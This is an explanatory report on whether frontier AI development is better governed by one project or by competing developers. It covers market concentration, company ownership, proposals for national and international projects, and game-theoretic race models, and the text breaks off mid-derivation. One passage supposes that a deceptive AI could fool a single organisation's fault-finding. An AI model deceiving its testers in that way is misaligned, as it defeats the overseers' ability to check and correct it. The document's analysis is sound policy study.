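# Concentrated Control or Competition in Frontier AI Development: Which Leads to Better Decisions?

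## What are concentrated control and a worse decision?

Concentration in frontier AI development is the degree to which a few organisations, or a few people within them, control the building of the most capable AI systems. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China are all arguably frontier developers. Their choices about safety, release and research affect many people who never buy their products, and people have long disagreed about whether those choices would be better with fewer developers, only one, or many more.

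Competition, here, means that separate developers decide independently and each gains from doing better than the others. Coordination means that separate developers follow a common rule, either because they agreed to it or because a government imposed it. An industry can therefore become more coordinated while the number of developers stays the same. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms that an agreement could take: testing one another's models, sharing reports of accidents and near-misses, pooling computing power for safety work, or pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

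### Four kinds of concentration

People use "concentrated control" for at least four situations, and an argument about one of them often fails for another.

Even in a market with few developers, each decides for itself and has reason to outdo the others, so two companies can compete as hard as ten.

A single project, formed by merger or run by a state, eliminates competition, at least within one country. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, contains a mild version of this idea. If a safety-conscious project comes close to human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it.

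Control within a company can rest with a few people, however many companies there are. Anthropic is an unusually well-documented example because it listed on the stock market in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, a company owned by the seven co-founders receives one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The founders' voting power far exceeds their ownership stake, which is only about 10 per cent by the figures in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

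Finally, only a few companies may supply the chips and cloud computing that every developer needs. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic alone has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners including Amazon and Google. A supplier that large can affect which developers grow and how fast, even if it never trains a frontier model.

Concentration of control across developers and concentration within each developer can move in opposite directions. Splitting a large AI company in two would add a developer but might leave each half under one founder's control. A merged project under a broad public board would leave only one developer but spread power inside it more widely than any of today's companies do.

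### The frontier in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives each developer's best-scoring model released by the end of June 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | closed |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | closed |
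| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | closed |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | closed |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | closed |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | open |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | open |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | open |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | closed |

For scale, 8 points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are too close to rank, since their margins of error overlap almost entirely, and both are about 6 points ahead of Google. Newer models have since been released, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which uses its own index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta the third-ranked developer. The two indexes from 2026 therefore have the same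 top two developers but a different third.

The leading model changes often. GPT-4 held the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the second-longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which is misleading because it counts every change of model, even within one company. Going by Epoch AI's scores, the lead seems to have passed between companies only twice from August 2025 to June 2026: to Google with Gemini 3 Pro in November, and back to OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in December. In the other changes during that period, one OpenAI model replaced another. This slightly overstates OpenAI's lead, because on 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic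 released models that scored 0.3 points apart. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, however small, and notes that several leads would last longer if only statistically clear gains counted.

Seven weeks is still short compared with a serious round of safety testing. At the median, a developer that holds back a finished model for seven weeks gives up all of its time at the top.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download and run, trail the leading models by a gap that varies with the date and the skill tested. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the gap at about three months. For the period starting in January 2026, it found an average of four months, or 8 index points. Later entries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its studies, give about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly (September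 2026) and six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October 2026). The last two figures come from narrower tests than the first two, so they do not establish that the general gap has widened.

The gap limits what a closed developer achieves by withholding a capability. Even if the leaders all refuse to release something, a downloadable model of roughly the same ability may follow within the year, and no company could recall it. In an Epoch AI study of 29 October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

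### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index: take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares.

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. The example in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* has four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent:

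$$30^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 + 20^2 = 2{,}600$$

If the two smaller firms merge, the new firm has 40 per cent and the index becomes $900 + 900 + 1{,}600 = 3{,}400$. The index rises by 800 because shares are squared, so one share of 40 counts for twice as much as two shares of 20. American authorities call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, and unequal shares raise the score, so any market with five or fewer firms is highly concentrated on this scale.

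The index is calculated from market shares, so officials at the U.S. Department of Justice first define the relevant market. For frontier AI, one could measure shares by revenue, users or computing power and get three different answers. None of them would measure which developer is most likely to reach a dangerous capability first, which is central to much of the debate about AI. A laboratory with hardly any sales would have a tiny share by revenue even if it were the closest to that capability.

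The index also treats each firm as a separate business, though at the frontier some firms gain when their rivals do well. After the listing, Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 per cent, according to an amended filing of 17 November reported in Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.8 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, but it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. As Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, the two companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI.

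Google's stake in Anthropic weakens its incentive to take business from Anthropic. If Google takes business worth $100 in profit, its share of Anthropic's profits falls by $13.70, so it gains $86.30 overall. If the lost business also leads Anthropic to rent fewer Google chips, Google gains even less. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be the same whether Google owned none of Anthropic or 13.7 per cent of it.

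Microsoft owns shares in both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. It holds roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's newsletter commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*. In November it joined AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC in a $26 billion private purchase of Anthropic stock. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), so Microsoft bought at most $6 billion, well under 1 per cent of Anthropic.

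AI Central argues that holdings like these align the companies' interests without any agreement between them. The holdings do reduce rivalry somewhat, but they come nowhere near turning the leaders into one firm. The Anthropic shares that Amazon and Google hold, and those sold privately in November, carry no votes, so their owners cannot use them to tell Anthropic what to do. And $86.30 out of $100 is still a strong reason to compete.

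### Which decisions, and worse by what standard?

Five decisions are at issue: how much to spend on safety, when to release a model, whether to pause, what to research, and whom to give access. Companies already face all five. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated documents that year on how they plan to manage such risks, though most of this remains voluntary. According to AI Central, Anthropic restricted a model called Mythos Preview to members of a consortium that scans critical infrastructure for security flaws. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI systems speed up the building of their successors and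 a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

Decision quality is how well a choice serves a stated goal, judged by what the decider could have known at the time rather than by how things turned out. A company that skips its tests has decided badly even if no accident follows. Decisions are hard to grade from outside because a careless but lucky industry can have the same accident record as a careful one for years.

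People also disagree about what the "stated goal" should be. One standard is the joint-profit benchmark, which is what the developers would choose if they maximised their combined profit. Another is social welfare, which adds everybody else's gains and losses. A third considers only the chance of catastrophe. In an invented example, the developers have a new model ready and nobody else can build one. A disaster would cost the world $1,000 billion, of which the developers would bear $50 billion, since a company cannot lose more than it has. The other amounts are also in billions of dollars.

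| Choice | Profit before disaster losses | Benefit to others | Chance of disaster | Expected joint profit | Expected social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 30 | 2% | 9 | 20 |
| Test for six months, then release | 7 | 24 | 0.5% | 6.75 | 26 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now brings the highest expected profit, at $9 billion ($10 billion less 2 per cent of $50 billion). Testing first is best for society, at $26 billion ($7 billion plus $24 billion, less 0.5 per cent of $1,000 billion). Anyone who cares only about avoiding disaster will never release at all. Three people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which choice is right, so a claim that concentration leads to worse decisions means little without a stated standard.

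Profit and welfare differ here because of externalities, which are harms or benefits to people other than the decision-maker. Of the $1,000 billion loss, $950 billion falls on outsiders, and a developer that considers only its own profits ignores that share. Users also gain $30 billion that the developers cannot charge for, and a developer that ignores this benefit may hold back a useful model for too long.

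First-mover advantage, the extra market share or power that goes to whoever releases or succeeds first, pulls developers away from the joint-profit benchmark itself. In a variant of the case, hasty versions break and drive customers away. Two developers each earn $3.5 billion if both wait and $3 billion if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns $5 billion and the other earns $1 billion. Each developer earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush, and both earn less than if they had both waited. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each take more risk than they would jointly choose.

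A merger would end that race, because a single owner would compare $7 billion with $6 billion and wait. But it would not address the $950 billion in the earlier case, where a single owner interested only in profit would still release at once.

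## Who wants fewer frontier developers, and who wants more?

Most people who want a single frontier developer want governments to own or supervise it, and few would choose a profit-seeking monopolist. This is partly because governments would have to consider risks to outsiders that a company can ignore, as Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

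The proposals mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than AGI.

### One project

The national version is often called a "Manhattan Project for AI". Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) associates it with Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and describes an American project that competes with a similar one in China. Its supporters have to assume that the US government could stay ahead of China and that the project would remain under democratic control once it succeeded. The original Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for oversight because, as Bostrom points out, Harry Truman did not know about it while he was vice-president.

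Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, allied governments such as those of the UK, Japan and South Korea, and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. His closest model is the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin develops the plane for an American-led group of countries that share the cost. He admits the program is notorious for running late and over budget. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has too many military uses and the risk of theft is too high.

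Belfield's argument starts from the cost of training. When he wrote, a frontier training run cost between $10 million and $100 million, and if past trends continued it would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run. Only the largest technology companies, single states or groups of states would then be able to pay. Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements and he does not weight the properties, so a reader who cares most about feasibility could accept every ranking and still prefer private companies. He also says his case weakens if progress stops depending on ever-larger clusters.

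Developers could voluntarily reduce their number by dropping out to help a rival. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI, and to start helping it. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise works only if OpenAI can tell that a rival is both careful and close to success, and then gives up its own chance of winning. The charter names no one outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival meets either condition.

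Five years later, OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join. Its alternative was an agreement to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, which would leave the developers separate.

### Many developers

OpenAI has since moved towards supporting competition. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the principles it published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for a rival, although the charter was still on its website in June. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They still want shared safety standards. By then OpenAI was one of the two leading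 developers and stood to lose its independence in a merger.

Altman wants neither a single company nor a single country to hold outsized power. In September 2026, he named two dangers, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*: that humanity loses control of AI, and that one person or company uses an extremely powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. His position assumes that several developers can stay close enough in capability to restrain one another without neglecting safety work to keep up.

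*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, gives further reasons to worry about a single organisation controlling frontier AI. Ruthless people would compete hardest to run it. It would probably spend less than a whole industry does on searching its systems for faults, so a deceptive AI might fool it more easily. Rival states might attack before the organisation could use its advantage. The essay concludes that a world with many powerful developers might be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

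Advocates of open models want to spread control beyond the companies that can afford a frontier training run, by letting anyone study and change a model. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues on safety grounds that developers should open their models earlier, because large numbers of users find flaws that a company's own testers miss. The essay also acknowledges the main danger, that widespread access to AI-enhanced biotechnology and hacking tools could enable many people to launch catastrophic attacks. Open release is safer only if it helps defenders more than attackers.

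Anti-monopoly writers favour blocking mergers and keeping chips and cloud computing open to newcomers, because a company without rivals can charge more, improve its products more slowly and spend its extra profits on political influence. This ordinary economic argument holds only if AI resembles other industries in the relevant ways. Bostrom agrees that if AGI is basically another general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and better value for customers.

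### Would one Western project be better than several?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson in 2024. The paper tries to compare the options more directly than most. Hadshar and Davidson use "centralising" to mean merging the existing Western projects or shutting down all but the leading one, and "Western" in practice mostly means American. They examine four variables.

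**Racing within the West.** A single project would have no Western competitor to beat. The benefit could be small, because teams inside the project might race one another and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. Competition can also improve safety (a "race to the top"). Developers examine their rivals' systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

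**Racing with China.** The size of the American lead matters most here, since a country that is far ahead can pause and still stay ahead. Pooling all Western computing power might speed up American development and so reduce the pressure to race later. But China might centralise in response. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 36. If a merger saved the Americans six months, their lead would grow from 12 months to 18. If China then merged its own projects and saved eight months, the lead would shrink to 10. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Pausing might also be politically harder for a project that politicians had founded to beat China, however large its lead.

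A single frontier AI project would increase the risk that a small group seizes power. Few people outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems than competing companies do, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, because officials would deal with one developer instead of dividing their attention among several. Lawmakers could require the project to sell access or accept outside oversight, but Hadshar and Davidson note that a government can reverse such rules more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

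**Information security.** A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target. The paper concludes that centralising would probably stop weaker thieves more reliably than it would stop China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have a stronger motive. A very large project could be more exposed than several smaller ones, because each extra employee and building gives attackers another way in.

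Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralising because they expect it to concentrate power much further and doubt that the benefits would outweigh this. They think centralising would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal the models. They also think governments could regulate racing among Western companies, and the United States could help several companies reach adequate security. Their view depends partly on their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They put this risk below 10 per cent, lower than many in the field do. They have not modelled the trade-off, and say that a higher estimate could reverse their conclusion. They are more confident that a well-designed version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other.

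They also reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. For example, if revenue were $250 billion and training cost each project $100 billion, two equal projects would each earn $125 billion and cover their costs. The government could also limit how far ahead the leader gets by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

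Readers raised several objections to the note. One thought it missed the most important point, that centralising would slow AI progress massively. People who think safety research needs more time would welcome that delay, but people who fear that China would use it to catch up would not.

Readers who replied disagreed about what to conclude from history. The Manhattan Project sped up work on the atomic bomb, but hardly anybody in the West had been building one, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a government merges existing projects. One reader offered nuclear fusion as a better comparison. On this account, many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of one type of reactor, the tokamak, won most of the funding and progress slowed drastically. Another reader argued that fusion was hard because the magnets and materials were not good enough, and that this difficulty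 led to centralisation rather than the other way round.

Some replies were more favourable to a single project. One reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that each adds people who might leak information. Another compared AGI development to drawing from an urn that contains some disastrous systems, so that every extra project is another chance to draw one. A third pointed out that the danger of concentrated human power matters only if humans remain in control of the AI, so the low estimate of misalignment risk is crucial.

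One practical objection to centralising was that whoever was president would choose who ran the project, and might choose badly. Pooled computing power would not guarantee speed, since progress also depends on thousands of small decisions by managers and researchers.

### Between one and many

Davidson suggested a compromise in the discussion of the note. A single project would carry out pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and test the result for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the model and compete to sell products based on it. Only the central project could increase the computing power used in pre-training, so Western developers would have no reason to race at that stage. The law would bar the project from selling AI services, so it could not earn monopoly profits and spend them on lobbying. The project would still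 have the strongest models first, including AI systems able to do AI research. Davidson acknowledged that nobody has yet shown how to limit its power reliably.

Bostrom focuses on who owns the developers. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States, can buy their shares. The host government regulates safety but promises not to seize the companies. Wealthy and powerful people would have a personal reason to defend the arrangement, and rival countries would have a share in the profits and some votes, which might make them a little less desperate to win the race to AGI. The model works only if investors believe the host government will keep its promise even when the companies become enormously valuable.

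Bostrom also claims that his model would be more equal than an American national project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If the 4.2 per cent of humanity who live in the United States owned the project equally and everybody else owned nothing, the coefficient would be

$$G = 1 - 0.042 \approx 0.96$$

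He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. That is still extremely unequal, and he concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

Bostrom's model has a one-company version and a several-company version, and he does not choose between them. In the one-company version, the government could subsidise a chosen company, hinder its competitors and let it buy them. The several-company version resembles the present industry. Anthropic's stock-market listing made the resemblance slightly closer, although the founders' special share limits what other shareholders can decide. Having several companies would make sense if AGI were like earlier technologies. But if the main danger is misaligned superintelligence, the leader may need to pause while it tests safeguards, which is harder with rivals close behind. A company's refusal to build a harmful product also achieves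 less when a competitor can build it instead.

William MacAskill, also at Forethought, tentatively favours a single project under several governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes his plan, which he presents as work in progress. The plan borrows from Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organisation whose members voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

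MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that if it gave the project a long enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous points. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 per cent, and new members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

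The founders' consent matters because, without it, the United States could end up able to pass major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their non-voting shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over the two-thirds needed. The draft treaty attached to the plan requires only that vote, not the founders' consent. The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

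MacAskill shares many of Hadshar and Davidson's worries, and he lists bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power among his own doubts. He hopes that governments inside one project would restrain one another, while Hadshar and Davidson would rely mainly on separate, regulated projects.

| Position | Frontier developers | Factual claim on which it depends |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One per country | The government can stay ahead of rivals while voters keep control of it |
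| Allied partnership (Belfield) | One for the United States and its allies | Frontier AI will keep needing clusters too expensive for most companies and states |
| Charter clause (OpenAI) | Fewer as AGI approaches | A developer can recognise a careful rival close to success and will step aside for it |
| International project (MacAskill) | One under several governments | Member governments can restrain the United States and will use their lead to slow down |
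| Open models | Many | Defenders gain more from open access than attackers do |
| Anti-monopoly policy | Many | Competition in AI brings the same benefits as in other industries |
| Fear of one unaccountable winner | Several | Developers will stay close enough in capability to restrain one another |
| Separate, regulated projects (Hadshar and Davidson) | Several | Governments can limit racing and secure several projects |
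| Single pre-training project (Davidson) | One for pre-training, several for products | Legal limits will hold against the project with the strongest models |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | One or several | Governments will respect shareholders' rights when AGI becomes enormously valuable |

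## Does each added competitor raise the risk of disaster?

The main economic argument for fewer frontier developers is that a developer keeps most of the benefit of going faster, while everyone shares the danger. Several economists and philosophers have modeled this argument mathematically. In most of their models, an extra developer makes disaster more likely, though by widely varying amounts. In one, an extra developer sometimes makes disaster less likely.

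### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for real companies. Suppose $N$ identical developers each choose a speed $x_i$, and their speeds add up to $X$. They share a prize worth $V$ in proportion to speed, so a developer that contributes a fifth of the total speed gets a fifth of the prize. Speed also creates a shared hazard, which is a risk of disaster that strikes every developer whichever of them causes it. Disaster happens with probability $aX$, where $a$ is the danger per unit of speed, and it destroys the prize for everyone. Developer $i$ therefore expects

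$$u_i = V\,\frac{x_i}{X}\,(1-aX) = V\left(\frac{x_i}{X}-a x_i\right)$$

The developer's best speed is the one at which going slightly faster no longer helps. Differentiating with respect to $x_i$, with the rivals' speeds held fixed, gives

$$\frac{X-x_i}{X^2}=a$$

The left side is the extra share of the prize that a little more speed brings, and the right side is the cost of the extra danger to that developer. Because the developers are identical, each contributes $x_i = X/N$. Substituting this gives the risk of disaster:

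$$\frac{1}{X}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)=a \quad\Rightarrow\quad aX=\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer can gain by changing its own speed alone. The risk is 0 with one developer, 50 per cent with two, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five.

In the model, a single developer takes no risk because it already has the whole prize and loses nothing by waiting. A real monopolist would lose income by waiting and might fear a foreign rival, so an estimate of zero risk is too optimistic.

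Now suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster. One developer wins the entire prize, its chance of winning is its share of total speed, and the risk depends only on its own speed:

$$u_i = V\,\frac{x_i}{X}\,(1-a x_i)$$

Differentiating again, and writing $x$ for the speed that all the developers end up choosing, gives

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,(1-ax)=ax \quad\Rightarrow\quad ax=\frac{N-1}{2N-1}$$

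This risk never reaches 50 per cent, however many developers there are.

| Developers | Risk if any developer can cause disaster | Part of that risk from each developer | Risk if only the winner can cause disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 points | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25 points | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 22 points | 40% |
| 5 | 80% | 16 points | 44% |

The two versions also differ in how each developer behaves. When any developer can cause the disaster, each one goes more slowly in a race of five than in a race of two, and the total risk rises only because there are more of them. When only the winner can cause it, every developer goes faster as competitors are added, because a developer with a small chance of winning has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

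It therefore matters whether a developer that is losing the race can still cause a catastrophe. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that it can, because its AI may also be misaligned. In their model of two rivals, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows, because the loser is usually the weaker developer, which cuts more corners, and because each developer is tempted to rely on the other's safety work.

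In both versions of the toy model, the first rival adds the most risk. With a shared hazard, going from one developer to two adds 50 percentage points, while going from four to five adds only 5. The argument for a single project is therefore much stronger than the one for merging two of six companies.

### When an extra team makes the race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced this way of thinking about AI, and later models build on it. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

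A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the "enmity" between teams. When $e=0$, a team does not mind who wins, and when $e=1$, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of teams, and that victory is now more dangerous, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

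$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{risk}=1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

When $\mu=e$, the formula gives a risk of $(n-1)/n$, the same as in the first toy model, even though only the winner can cause a disaster here. The 50 per cent ceiling in the second toy model therefore depends on how the race is decided as well as on who can cause harm. In that model, a slightly faster developer is only slightly more likely to win, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leading developer always wins, however small its lead.

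The effect of an extra team depends on what the teams know. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 0.5. At $\mu=1$, a team can gain as much by abandoning safety as the strongest possible team gains from its ability. At $\mu=6$, ability matters much more than skimping on safety.

| What each team knows | $\mu=1$, 2 teams | $\mu=1$, 5 teams | $\mu=6$, 2 teams | $\mu=6$, 5 teams |
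|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race. In every other case in the table, extra teams raise the risk or leave it at zero.

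Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous. With two teams that know nothing and $\mu=1$, the risk is 50 per cent at an enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. None of these steps requires changing the number of teams.

They also found that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. Emery and colleagues think this applies only to races in which a tiny lead guarantees victory. Learning each other's capabilities may make teams race harder if they are close together and relax if they are far apart. When luck also helps decide the winner, the relaxing effect matters more, and public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than secrecy.

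### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its portion between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool in the model, more of it goes to speed, because each firm tries to outpace the others. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

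They also identify a critical number of firms. A firm that builds AGI can expect to benefit if there are fewer firms than this, but if there are more, AGI becomes so dangerous that even the winner should expect to end up worse off. The firms still race because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they might as well take part and hope to win, Dziuda explained in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school.

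An invented example shows the arithmetic. Four firms are racing, with a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each firm in the industry $100 billion. A fifth firm expects to lose $50 billion if it stays out. If it joins, the risk rises to 52 per cent, but it gets a one-in-five chance of winning $60 billion if there is no disaster. Its expected result, in billions, is

$$0.48\times\frac{60}{5}-0.52\times 100\approx -46.2$$

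Losing $46.2 billion is better than losing $50 billion, so the firm joins. All five would be better off if nobody built the system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes similar behaviour in a separate model. The paper calls the conditions that produce this behaviour the "suicide region" and argues that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment.

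More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it safer also depends on the critical number. With fewer firms than that, extra resources make AGI less likely to be disastrous, and with more firms they make it more likely to be. One possible explanation is that below the critical number, each firm wants to survive and enjoy a valuable prize, so it has good reason to invest in safety as well as speed. Above it, each firm races mainly because AGI is coming anyway, and it may need the extra resources to keep up with rivals that have also become richer.

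Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore do not recommend simply taxing computing power. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the remaining ones, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. The model also gives a reason for a cautious public project, which could make private firms more careful. Like the calls for a single government project, this reason assumes that the government would keep its project cautious.

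### Gan's estimate of how fast developers race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the race among three developers during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

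Danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research gradually reduces both dangers. Slower progress gives developers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes them for longer to the dangers of the models they already have. Gan measures this tradeoff by the "value of a month", the fall in total hazard from one more month of delay.

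Developers that follow a common rule on research wait as long as a month's delay removes more hazard than it costs them in postponed profits. Gan sets that cost, $r$, at 0.25 per cent a month. Racing developers demand a much larger safety gain before they will wait. They stop speeding up only where the value of a month, $v$, reaches

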